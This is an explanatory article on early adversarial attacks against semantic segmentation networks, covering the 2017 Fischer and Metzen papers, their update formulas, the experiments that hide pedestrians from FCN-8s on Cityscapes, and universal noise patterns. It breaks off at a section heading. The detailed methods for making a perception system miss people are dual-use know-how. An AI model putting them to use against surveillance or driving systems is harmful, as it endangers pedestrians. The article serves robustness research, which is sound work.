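# Jan Hendrik Metzen's early work on adversarial examples for semantic segmentation

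## Semantic segmentation and adversarial perturbations in early 2017

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. By 2017 the best programs for this task were deep neural networks. Like networks that classify whole images, they were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often too faint for people to notice, that make a network give a wrong output. Someone who knows the network can compute such a change, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

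Jan Hendrik Metzen, a machine-learning researcher then at the German company Bosch, co-wrote two papers on adversarial examples for segmentation in the spring of 2017. In a short workshop paper, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) hid nearly all pixels of a chosen class from a segmentation network. The following month, the same four people posted a longer paper with Metzen as first author, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017). In it, they computed single noise patterns that each fool the network on most images, including images not used in the computation. Both papers use the same network and collection of street scenes, and both adapt an attack that other researchers had built for image classification.

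### A class for every pixel

An image classifier outputs one list of probabilities per picture, with a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. A segmentation network outputs such a list for each pixel. For a street photograph of 2048 by 1024 pixels, that makes about 2.1 million predictions, which together form a map outlining the roads, cars and people in the scene. The map does not separate individuals, so two pedestrians who overlap in the picture form a single region of the class person.

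An attacker has to change only one prediction to fool a classifier, but may have to change thousands of neighbouring predictions to fool a segmentation network, often while leaving the rest of the segmentation map unchanged. The attacker also cannot treat each pixel separately, because the predictions for neighbouring pixels depend on wide, largely overlapping areas of the image. Noise that helps the attack at one pixel can therefore hinder it at the next. Metzen and colleagues concluded that segmentation presumably leaves less room for adversarial perturbations than classification does.

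### FCN-8s and the Cityscapes images

Both papers use FCN-8s, a network that Long, Shelhamer and Darrell built by converting the image classifier VGG16 (*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, 2014). VGG16 has 16 layers of adjustable weights and was trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Most of its layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly every patch matches each filter. Between them are five pooling layers, each of which halves the height and width of the result (*Recognizing Challenging Handwritten Annotations with Fully Convolutional Networks*, 2018). Together they divide each side by 32, so an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels shrinks to a grid of roughly 64 by 32 cells.

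In the original VGG16, the last three layers then combine the whole grid into one list of scores, losing all information about position. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell rewrote these layers as convolutions too, so the converted network produces a list of class scores for every cell of the grid. Together, these scores form a coarse map of where each class appears. This half of the network is called the encoder.

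A cell of 32 by 32 pixels is too coarse for street scenes, where a distant pedestrian may be narrower than that. The second half of FCN-8s therefore enlarges the map step by step to the size of the input, computing each new value as a weighted average of its neighbours. FCN-32s, a version that does only this, produces blurred outlines. FCN-8s also adds two finer maps to the enlarged map, taken from earlier layers of the encoder where the image has shrunk only by factors of 16 and 8. The 8 in the name is the reduction factor of the finer of these two maps.

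By 2017, other segmentation networks outperformed FCN-8s. Metzen and colleagues chose it because it was one of the first and most prominent architectures of its kind. This makes it a reasonable test case, though results on one network may not hold for others.

The images come from Cityscapes, a dataset released in 2016. Its makers drove a car with a camera through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, and had annotators label the recorded scenes pixel by pixel. The standard evaluation uses 19 classes, among them road, pavement, building, car, rider and person. The finely labelled part has 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation, which researchers keep out of training and use to measure how well a network does on new scenes. The makers withhold the labels for a further test set.

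The usual measure of segmentation quality is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area of overlap between a predicted region and a reference region divided by their combined area. Suppose annotators marked 100 pixels of an image as person, the network predicts person for 80 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both sets. The combined area is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. If the image has 10,000 pixels, the network has labelled 99.4% of them correctly as person or not person, since it missed 40 and wrongly added 20. The percentage of correct pixels can therefore be high even when a network segments a small class poorly. For a whole dataset, researchers add up the pixel counts over all images, compute one IoU per class and report the average.

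### How an attacker computes the noise

Training a network requires a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, or how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

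An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number for each colour value of each pixel, which is positive if slightly increasing that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it.

The method that started this line of research was slower. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r for which the classifier assigns the label l to x + r, with all colour values staying in their permitted range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in general. They approximated it by minimising a sum of two terms,

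c · |r| + loss(x + r, l),

where the first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any output other than l. A numerical optimiser handled the minimisation, and a search over the weight c found a setting at which the label actually changed. They also found that the perturbations transfer: an image altered to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture, or one trained on different data.

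A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the computation to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_true))

Here J is the loss, y_true the correct class and ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, not its size. The noise limit ε is the most that any colour value may change. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a colour value of 120 becomes 128 where the gradient is positive and 112 where it is negative. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the network away from the correct class without choosing which wrong class it predicts.

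Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported that one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The images were small pictures of handwritten digits, and the noise limit was equivalent to about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to be easily visible.

Their explanation for why such a crude step works is that networks behave almost linearly around a given image. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of typical size m, noise of strength ε that matches the sign of every weight shifts the output by ε·m·n, because all the contributions add up. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and shifts the output by only about ε·m·√n. For a colour image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, n is about 6.3 million, so the matched noise would be some 2,500 times as effective. This holds for a linear model, but real networks are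 less linear than the argument requires. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on networks made of many linear pieces, and found that an image and its adversarial version typically lie on different pieces, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The reason the method works is therefore less settled than the original paper suggested.

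The attack that Metzen and the other three authors took over comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They replaced the single large step with many small ones and gave the attack a destination. Their reason was practical. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them close relatives, and an untargeted attack may achieve no more than swapping one breed of sled dog for another. So they aimed at the class that the network considered least likely for the image, and called this the least-likely class method:

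X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip { Xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(Xₙ, y_target)) }

The minus sign means that this method descends the loss for the target class, making the target more probable with each step, whereas the fast method climbs the loss for the correct class. The step size α was 1, so each colour value moves by one unit at a time. After every step, the clipping function keeps each value within ε of the original image and within the range from 0 to 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which for ε = 8 gives ten. That is enough for a colour value to change by the full ε. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, the noise can follow curvature in the loss that a single step ignores.

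Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with noise limits (ε) from 2 to 128. Even at the low end, the fast method halved the accuracy of the network's top answer. Raising ε to about 32 did little to strengthen the attack, and at the highest settings the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. The least-likely method caused the network to misclassify most images at fairly small ε. In their remaining experiments, they kept ε at 16 or below, where people notice only slight noise, if any.

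Metzen and colleagues pointed out that the target in the formula can be any class, not just the least likely one. The method extends easily to segmentation. The attacker specifies a class for every pixel, which gives a target segmentation, and averages the loss over all pixels before taking the gradient.

All of these computations need the gradient, and computing it directly requires the network's weights. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines the term broadly, as a setting with no restriction on what the attacker knows, including the model's parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but may train a substitute network on similar data, attack that, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Kurakin and colleagues assumed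 full knowledge of the model for their main experiments, and Metzen and colleagues also assumed access to the network. This assumption suits a study of how fragile a network is, but the results give little indication of how easily an outsider could attack a product whose weights are secret.

### The authors and the order of the papers

Volker Fischer and Metzen worked at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. Mummadi Chaithanya Kumar, who later published as Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi, and Thomas Brox were at the University of Freiburg. Brox was already well known in segmentation for co-authoring U-Net, a 2015 network for biomedical images.

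Metzen came to the subject from robotics. Metzen's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Bremen in 2014, research on robot learning and brain-computer interfaces, and a post at Bosch from March 2016, a year before the workshop paper. Metzen stayed at Bosch until August 2024, in the last years as a senior expert on robust perception, and then joined the German company Aleph Alpha to work on training language models. *Jan Hendrik Metzen's website* still lists that position. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reported in September 2026 that Aleph Alpha had agreed to merge with the Canadian company Cohere, pending regulatory approval. The combined company will keep the Cohere name, according to Soltys (2026) in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*.

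In December 2016, before the workshop paper, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2016) computed gradient-based perturbations for a segmentation network in *Adversarial Deep Structural Networks for Mammographic Mass Segmentation*. The workshop paper can therefore be called the first on adversarial examples for segmentation only in a narrower sense. Zhu and colleagues' network marked tumour-like masses in 40 by 40 pixel crops of breast X-rays. They had very little data; one of their two datasets had 58 masses for training and 58 for testing. A network can practically memorise so few examples, so they trained it on both clean and perturbed images, which is called adversarial training, to make it less sensitive to incidental detail.

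In a 2017 revision of the paper, Zhu and colleagues reported that adversarial training slightly raised their basic network's Dice score, from 89.48% to 89.71% on one dataset and from 90.21% to 90.78% on the other. The Dice index is related to IoU and equals twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. They used the perturbations to improve the network's results on ordinary images and reported no attack on the finished network.

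Fischer and colleagues posted their paper on 3 March 2017, using perturbations to corrupt the output of a trained network. On 24 March, Cihang Xie and colleagues posted a paper that attacked both segmentation and object detection, the task of finding objects and drawing boxes around them. Like Fischer's method, their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation, optimises a loss over many targets at once, which are pixels in segmentation and candidate boxes in detection. They tested a range of networks and found that the perturbations transfer between them, most strongly when the networks share an architecture, and to some extent even between the two tasks. The two groups evidently worked in parallel, since three weeks is too short for one paper to have prompted the other's experiments.

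The paper on universal perturbations followed in April. The workshop paper also appeared that month, in the workshop track of the International Conference on Learning Representations in Toulon. Metzen and colleagues described the extension of adversarial examples to segmentation and detection as concurrent with their work, and cited the mammogram study as an earlier use of adversarial examples in training.

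## The workshop experiment that hid people from a segmentation network

A targeted attack on a segmentation network needs a false map that assigns a class to every pixel. Fischer and colleagues wanted a map that contained no people but otherwise looked like the network's ordinary output. They built one for each image, computed noise that pushes the network towards it, and counted how many pixels had changed class.

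### Building a street without people

The attacker first runs the network on the unaltered image and records the predicted class of every pixel. Each pixel predicted as person then takes the class of the nearest pixel that is not person. All other pixels keep their predicted class. On a strip of four pixels, the rule works like this (sidewalk is the Cityscapes name for the pavement):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
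|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | road | person | person | sidewalk |
| Target | road | road | sidewalk | sidewalk |

In a full image, the attacker searches for the nearest pixel in two dimensions. Metzen and colleagues reused the procedure in their later paper and wrote it out as a formula. For a person pixel in row i and column j, the attacker finds the non-person pixel in row i′ and column j′ with the smallest value of (i′ − i)² + (j′ − j)² and copies its class.

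This way of filling the hole is crude because it doesn't take into account what is really behind the person. If a pedestrian stands on the sidewalk in front of a house, the shoes are labeled as sidewalk and the head as building, with a seam somewhere in between. Fischer and colleagues chose the rule because the result looks more natural than an arbitrary replacement would. Metzen and colleagues later explained that an attacker would want this so that a person monitoring the system sees roughly the map they expect.

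Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, noted that attacks which accept any wrong class can produce unrealistic maps that a system could easily filter out. They agreed that filling from the nearest neighbour gives natural labels, but objected that it is generally unclear which class an attacker should erase. This matters little to an attacker who wants to hide people, but more to a researcher who wants to rank networks by robustness, because the ranking might depend on the class chosen.

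### Why the target comes from the prediction

Fischer and colleagues built the target from the network's prediction, rather than from the correct labels Cityscapes has for the validation images, because they wanted to fool the network relative to its own output on the clean image. Metzen and colleagues added that a real attacker does not know the true labels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, reported that labeling and checking a single image took more than an hour and a half on average. An attacker with access to the network gets a predicted map almost immediately.

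Building the target from the prediction has the further advantage that only the pixels the network labelled as person need to change. A target built from the true labels would differ from the prediction wherever the network had made a mistake, so the noise would have to correct those mistakes as well as hide the people.

The choice also means that the experiment measures changes in the network's output, which is not quite the same as counting the real people who disappear from it. A distant pedestrian that the network misses in the clean image is never counted, and a signpost that it misclassifies as a person counts as something to hide.

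### The update rule

With the target fixed, Fischer and colleagues computed the noise using the least-likely method of Kurakin and colleagues, replacing the single target class with the target segmentation:

ξ(0) = 0

ξ(n+1) = Clip_ε { ξ(n) − α · sgn( ∇ₓ J( f(x + ξ(n)), y_target ) ) }

Here, x is the original image, ξ(n) is the noise after n steps, f(x + ξ(n)) is the network's output for the noisy image, and y_target is the map without people. The loss J, its gradient ∇ₓ J and the sign function sgn work as in the original method, so each step shifts the colour values in the direction that makes the target map more probable.

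As before, the step size α is 1 and Clip_ε keeps each entry of the noise between −ε and ε. The original rule also keeps the altered image's colour values between 0 and 255, but the workshop paper's clipping function limits only the noise. As printed, it would let a colour value of 250 rise to 260, which an ordinary image file cannot store. This affects only very bright and very dark pixels and is unlikely to change the results much.

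The number of steps is again min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which is 12.5 for ε = 10. The workshop paper does not specify whether to round this up to 13 or down to 12. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, rounded down when they used the formula for other attacks. (This is Asja Fischer, not Volker Fischer.) The choice hardly matters, because with either number of steps a colour value can take one early step in the wrong direction and still reach the limit of 10, but will fall short after two.

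The loss covers the whole map, so a step that turns a pedestrian into sidewalk but also turns part of a nearby car into road lowers the loss at the pedestrian and raises it at the car. Keeping the other labels unchanged in the target therefore helps limit the damage the noise does to the rest of the map.

### Most person pixels disappear

Fischer and colleagues trained their own FCN-8s on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels and reached an IoU of 55.5%. They then attacked the validation images at the same size with several values of ε, trying each time to hide the person class.

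They scored the attack with two percentages. The percentage of person pixels hidden is the share of pixels first predicted as person that the network assigns to another class after the attack. The percentage of background pixels preserved is the share of all other pixels that keep their original predicted class.

At ε of about 10, the noise hid an average of over 85% of person pixels and preserved an average of over 97% of background pixels across the validation set. In the example image that Fischer and colleagues printed, the nearest-neighbour filling has replaced almost all the person pixels, and the rest of the map is nearly unchanged. They had to magnify the noise eight times to make it visible in print.

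They described the noise as hard to detect, apparently judging by eye, since the paper reports no test with viewers. Metzen and colleagues, who used the same limit of 10, were slightly more cautious and said that people can perceive such noise on closer inspection. The workshop abstract describes misclassifying almost all pixels of the chosen class, which fits the printed example better than the average of a little over 85%.

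The network's IoU of 55.5% was low, even for its architecture. Cordts and colleagues had reached 61.9% with an FCN-8s at the same reduced size, although they also trained on the validation images and tested on other scenes. The later paper makes it unlikely that the attack worked only because the network was poorly trained. Metzen and colleagues trained an FCN-8s that scored 64.8% on the same validation images, and noise computed separately for each image achieved both goals nearly perfectly. They had also improved the attack, partly by ignoring pixels that the network already assigned to their target class with more than 75% confidence, which gave the remaining pixels more influence on the noise. Because the attack changed too, the two experiments cannot show whether the better network was easier or harder to fool, but better training clearly did not protect it.

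### Keeping the noise only on the people

In a second test, Fischer and colleagues took the noise they had already computed and deleted it everywhere except on the pixels the network had predicted as person. They did not run the optimisation again under this restriction. People usually fill only a small part of a street scene, so this removed the noise from most of the image.

In the printed example, the remaining noise still hid most of the person pixels and left the background intact. Across the validation set, the restricted noise hid fewer person pixels when the noise limit ε was small, but the share recovered at larger ε. The background was preserved even at small ε. Fischer and colleagues inferred that the noise on the people themselves is especially important for hiding them.

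The evidence supports this, within limits. Deleting the noise in the surroundings did not bring the people back at every noise limit, as it should have if that noise were mainly responsible for hiding them. The loss at small ε shows that the surroundings do contribute, as one would expect with a network that bases each prediction on a wide area of the image. When every colour value may change only slightly, the attack seems to require changes to neighbouring pixels as well.

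The reverse test, with noise everywhere except on the people, would have made the inference firmer, but the paper does not report one. It would also have helped to restrict the noise to the people from the start. Fischer and colleagues computed the noise on the people together with the noise they later deleted, so the remaining noise may have depended on the deleted part. An attacker who planned for the restriction could probably do better, so their result is best read as a minimum for what such an attack can achieve.

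### What the two percentages leave out

Suppose the network labels 5,000 pixels as person in a 1024 by 512 image, about 1% of its 524,288 pixels. Suppose also that the attack exactly matches the rounded figures for the main result, hiding 85% of the person pixels and preserving 97% of the background.

| | Unaltered image | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original person pixels still labelled person | 5,000 | 750 |
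| Background pixels with a changed class | 0 | about 15,600 |
| Pixels that match the target | 99.0% | at most 96.9% |

In the last row, doing nothing scores higher than an attack that removes most of the people, because the score measures agreement with the target over the whole image. The target differs from the original prediction in only 1% of the pixels, and the attack disturbs more background pixels than that. Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring people and background separately.

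Whole-image scores cause this problem in practice. Rony and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least 99% of pixels met its goal. That threshold suited their own targets, which replaced the entire map, but in the invented example the unaltered image would pass and the attacked image would fail. Maag and colleagues tested several attacks, including one that removed the class "person", and measured the share of wrongly predicted pixels in the image. They explained that attacks that delete a class scored relatively low because they leave most of the map unchanged.

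The separate percentages also don't show where the changed pixels are or what their new labels are. In the example, a 3% change in the background affects 15,600 pixels, about three times as many as the people occupied. Those pixels might lie in thin lines along the edges of buildings and trees, where few observers would notice them, or they might form a single block in which a parked car has vanished. Some could even be labeled as person, since a false pedestrian in the background lowers only the background score. An attack can therefore preserve 97% of the background and still make changes that a human monitor would spot.

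The 750 remaining person pixels are just as ambiguous. If the 5,000 pixels belonged to five people of equal size, each might keep 150 scattered pixels, or four might disappear completely while the fifth keeps three quarters of their pixels. The percentage also depends on how large each person appears. If a nearby pedestrian covers 4,500 pixels and a distant one covers 500, an attack that erases only the nearby one hides 90% of the person pixels but only half of the people.

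Cordts and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in IoU, which favours objects that cover a large area. For Cityscapes, they introduced a second version that gives more weight to pixels of small objects and less to pixels of large ones. The same weighting would suit an attack on pedestrians, because the Cityscapes annotations mark each person separately.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting an attacked video frame as a success only if the object detector misses every pedestrian in it. By that standard, the case with four vanished people and one visible person is a failure, even though 85% of the person pixels are hidden. Detectors do not label pixels, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. Still, an attack can hide a high share of person pixels but hide everyone in only a small share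 of images.

The definition of hidden is also generous, because any class other than person counts, whether or not it is the class in the target. Cityscapes has a separate class, rider, for people on bicycles, motorcycles and other devices. A pedestrian relabelled as a rider would count as fully hidden, although the output would still show a person in the same place. Fischer and colleagues do not report how many hidden pixels took the intended class, so the evidence for convincing replacements comes from the printed example, not the scores.

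### Limits and open questions

The experiment covers one network and one class, person, although the workshop paper's abstract refers to a chosen class in general. People are small or narrow in most street scenes, so the nearest other class is usually only a few pixels away. Removing the road would mean relabelling a large continuous area, much of it far from any other class, and the paper has no results for a case like that.

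Fischer and colleagues also assumed a strong attacker, with white-box access to the network and the ability to compute new noise for each image. The Cityscapes camera recorded 17 frames per second, so to hide people in its live video with this method, an attacker would have to compute more than 200 gradients every second and insert the noise before each frame reached the network. Noise that works on many images would remove most of this effort, and the same four researchers studied it next.

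Even then, the attacker would need exact control over the digital input. Fischer and colleagues added the noise directly to the stored, already reduced images, so every value reached the network exactly as computed. Metzen and colleagues acknowledged in the later paper that their method does not directly allow an attack in the physical world. The workshop experiment shows that a small change to the input is enough to remove most of the people from this network's output, but not that anyone could produce that change from outside the computer.

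Fischer and colleagues ended with four topics for future work: testing the attack on better-performing networks, comparing different architectures, developing more sophisticated measures of how effective an attack on segmentation is, and investigating whether such adversarial examples could be applied in the physical world. Their call for better measures suggests they knew that their two percentages were a first attempt.

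Kurakin and colleagues had already tested physical attacks on image classification. They printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. But their printouts contained the whole picture, including the noise. An attacker cannot print a real street scene, so the noise would have to be on the pedestrian's clothes, on nearby surfaces or on the camera itself, and keep working as the pedestrian moved.

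## One noise pattern for many images

An attacker cannot compute noise for a particular image if the noise has to be ready before the camera records the scene. Metzen, Kumar, Brox and Fischer therefore looked for noise that they could compute once, on a set of training images, and then add to other images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and three colleagues had already found such universal perturbations for image classifiers. Their program went through the training images in turn and adjusted the noise whenever it failed to fool the classifier on the current one. It did not control which wrong class the classifier predicted, whereas Metzen and colleagues wanted to choose the predicted class for every pixel.

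### Pixels that pull in opposite directions

It was not obvious that universal noise existed. Neighbouring predictions depend on overlapping areas of the image, so their gradients can have opposite signs at the same colour value, and the noise can change that value in only one direction. With universal noise, the same conflict also arises between images, because a spot that shows asphalt in one photograph may show a pedestrian in another.

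The usual loss makes this competition worse. A pixel classified as its target class with a probability of 0.8 still contributes a loss of 0.22, which would fall to 0.05 at a probability of 0.95. The attack therefore keeps adjusting the noise to raise the confidence of pixels that already have their target class, which sometimes keeps other pixels from reaching theirs. To prevent this, Metzen and colleagues set the loss to zero for any pixel whose target class the network predicts with a confidence above 0.75. If a later step lowers the confidence below that threshold, the pixel's loss counts again.

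### Computing the noise once

The update rule is the one from the workshop paper, except that it averages the gradient over m training images before taking the sign:

Ξ(0) = 0

Ξ(n+1) = Clip_ε { Ξ(n) − α · sgn( (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ₓ J( f(xₖ + Ξ(n)), y_target,ₖ ) ) }

Here Ξ is the universal noise, xₖ is the k-th training image and y_target,ₖ is its target segmentation. The images' gradients together determine whether each colour value goes up or down, and images with larger gradients have more influence.

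Metzen and colleagues took 60 steps of size 1, usually with ε = 10. To hide people, they used the 1,700 Cityscapes training images that contain pedestrians, so the 60 steps required 102,000 gradients. The workshop method would need about as many for eight minutes of video from the Cityscapes camera. But once the universal noise has been computed, the attacker only has to add it to each frame.

The computation needs no human labels, so an attacker could use any street footage. Metzen and colleagues still tested smaller sets, down to 100 images, because each extra image requires more computing time and more queries to the network, which might cost money or expose the attacker.

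Noise computed from few training images may overfit, meaning that it relies on details that other images lack. Noise for a 1024 by 512 pixel colour image has about 1.6 million adjustable values. Metzen and colleagues reduced that number by computing a smaller tile and repeating it across the image. A tile of 512 by 512 pixels fits twice, which halves the number of values.

The noise hid nearly 100% of person pixels in the training images, regardless of tile size or the number of images, so its failures on validation images were mostly due to overfitting. Using more training images or smaller tiles hid more people in the validation images, but smaller tiles also damaged the background more, so the 512-pixel tile was the compromise.

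### Why ω has to be so close to 1

An attacker who wants to hide people has two aims, removing them and leaving everything else alone. Metzen and colleagues introduced a weight, ω, to set the balance:

J_ω = (1/N) · [ ω · (summed loss of person pixels) + (1 − ω) · (summed loss of background pixels) ]

N is the number of pixels in the image. At ω = 0.5 the formula is half the ordinary loss, and the halving does not affect the update because the update uses only the sign of the gradient.

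Their preferred value was 0.9999, which is less lopsided than it looks because people occupy so few pixels. According to *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020), a study of training with extra labels, people make up 1.26% of all Cityscapes pixels. In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, that is about 6,600 person pixels against 518,000 others. The second column below shows how much of the total weight falls on people, calculated from this share. The other two give the results on validation images at ε = 10.

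| ω | Weight on person pixels | Person pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unweighted) | 1.3% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 56% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 92% | 86% |

Without the weight ω, the background counts almost 80 times as much as the people, and most of the people stay visible. Even ω = 0.9 gives the people only a tenth of the total weight, though their true share is somewhat higher because the images used for the attack all contain people. The two groups count equally at about ω = 0.987, and 0.9999 strongly favors the people. The background survives as well as it does partly because it matches the target from the start.

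Increasing the weighting brings diminishing returns. Going from no weighting to 0.9 hides another 29% of the person pixels and loses 2% of the background, whereas the last step in the table hides 4% more and loses 3%. Metzen and colleagues called 0.9999 a reasonable trade-off, but an attacker more worried about being noticed might well stop at 0.99.

### One segmentation for every scene

The first of the two main experiments used a static target, a single segmentation that the network should output for every image. Metzen and colleagues had a fixed surveillance camera in mind. An attacker could save the network's output for an empty scene and make the network repeat it during a burglary.

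Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so Metzen and his colleagues took on a harder task: they tried to make the network output the same map for any street. They chose the annotated map of one street in Mönchengladbach as the target and computed the noise on all 2,975 training images, without tiles or the weight ω. The success rate is the share of pixels whose predicted class matches the target.

| ε | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
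|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60.9% | 82.0% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Validation images | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

The noise works almost as well on new images as on those used to compute it. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large training set and the fixed target. A person looking at the altered photograph can still clearly see the original street.

The lower success rates need some caution because any two street scenes match to some extent. Based on the class shares in *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes*, two random Cityscapes pixels have the same class about one time in five. Pixels at the same position in different images will match more often, since the road is nearly always at the bottom. Metzen's paper gives no success rate for unaltered images, so it is hard to tell how much of the 60.9% at ε = 2 is due to the noise, though this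 hardly matters at ε = 10.

Magnified, the noise looks like the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When the network received only the noise as input, its output strongly resembled the target map. Metzen and colleagues suspected that the attack exploits deep networks' ability to recognise objects at low contrast as well as at high contrast. The faint target scene in the noise might then affect the output more than the higher-contrast scene in the photograph. They did not test this explanation.

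In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Poursaeed, Katsman and two colleagues tried the same target on their own FCN-8s. They trained a second network to produce the noise and reached 79.5%, 92.1% and 97.2% at ε = 5, 10 and 20, within about a percentage point of the original results. A version of the second network that took each image as input reached 87.0%, 96.3% and 98.2%. By that comparison, using one pattern for all images lowered the result by 7.5 percentage points at ε = 5 and by only one at ε = 20.

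### Hiding people wherever they stand

The second experiment used a dynamic target, the workshop paper's map without people, built separately for each image. This suits a moving camera because the rest of the map changes with the scene. It is also harder to achieve, since the noise has to erase people but can't be adapted to where they are in each image.

| ε | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
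| Person pixels hidden, training images | 40% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Background preserved, training images | 95% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Person pixels hidden, validation images | 34% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Background preserved, validation images | 94% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

At ε = 2 the noise is too weak to affect either group much. Raising ε from 10 to 20 hides hardly any more people but repairs more of the background.

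On the same network, noise made for each image hid the people and preserved the background almost perfectly. Universal noise hides people slightly less well and preserves a good deal less of the background. In an image with the average share of people, the 14% of the background that it fails to preserve is about 72,000 pixels, or eleven times the area of the people.

Metzen and colleagues conceded that the resulting maps look uneven and would probably make a person suspicious on close inspection. Their conclusion nevertheless describes the rest of the map as nearly unchanged, although only 86% of it stayed the same. The background is damaged almost as much on the training images, so overfitting cannot be the main cause. They thought a better optimisation method, or a better remedy for overfitting than tiles, might reduce the damage.

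Removing people is only one possible goal. In *The Attack Generator* (2019), Assion, Schlicht and colleagues from Volkswagen and the German company neurocat split the method into interchangeable parts. In one variant, they changed the target so that pedestrians appeared larger than in the original prediction. Shrinking them instead could give a false sense of distance. In another variant, they removed a pedestrian by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. They computed both attacks for a single image and printed examples without success rates, so the results illustrate what an attacker might attempt but give little evidence of how reliably it would work.

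### Other streets and other networks

Metzen and colleagues also added the Cityscapes noise to images from CamVid, an older collection of labelled driving video, without adapting anything. The network predicted the static target on 78% of pixels. The noise with the dynamic target hid 84.5% of person pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. An attacker can therefore prepare the noise on one collection of street scenes and use it on another, though it works less well there.

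The static-target noise computed for FCN-8s disrupted the output of PSPNet, a stronger segmentation network, but did not steer it towards the attacker's chosen scene. PSPNet normally reached an IoU of 75.8% with the true Cityscapes labels. The noise reduced this to 8.8%, but the IoU with the attacker's target was only 9.5%. An attacker who lacks a network's weights can therefore disrupt its output more easily than control it. The paper reports no PSPNet result for the noise that hides people, so it remained open whether that noise could remove pedestrians from a second network's output without disrupting the rest.

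Later work suggests that whether universal noise computed for one network even disrupts another depends on the two networks. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) noted that universal noise for segmentation looks different from one architecture to another. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023), Croce and Hein computed universal noise for SAM, a model that outlines objects on request, and added it to the input of another segmentation model, SEEM. At ε = 8, most of SEEM's segmentation maps stayed stable.

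In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) wrote that reliable transfer between segmentation architectures was an unsolved problem for adversarial patches, which are visible printed patterns. They computed a patch on two dissimilar networks at once. It lowered the IoU of four other networks by 10% to 17% of its original value. This drop was far smaller than PSPNet's collapse, but the patch covered only 1.9% of the image.

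Noise patterns still transfer well between closely related models. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (August 2026), Wang, Zhang and Yang attacked SAM3, which outlines every object that matches a typed phrase. They computed one pattern from just 100 images at ε = 8. It cut SAM3's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and outlining them accurately, from 59.4 to 18.7 across five datasets. The same pattern cut the score of the successor model, SAM3.1, from 45.8 to 13.7. The attack makes the model miss objects or outline them badly, without aiming for a particular map. At ε = 4 it barely worked, leaving SAM3 at 56.7.

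### Training against shared noise

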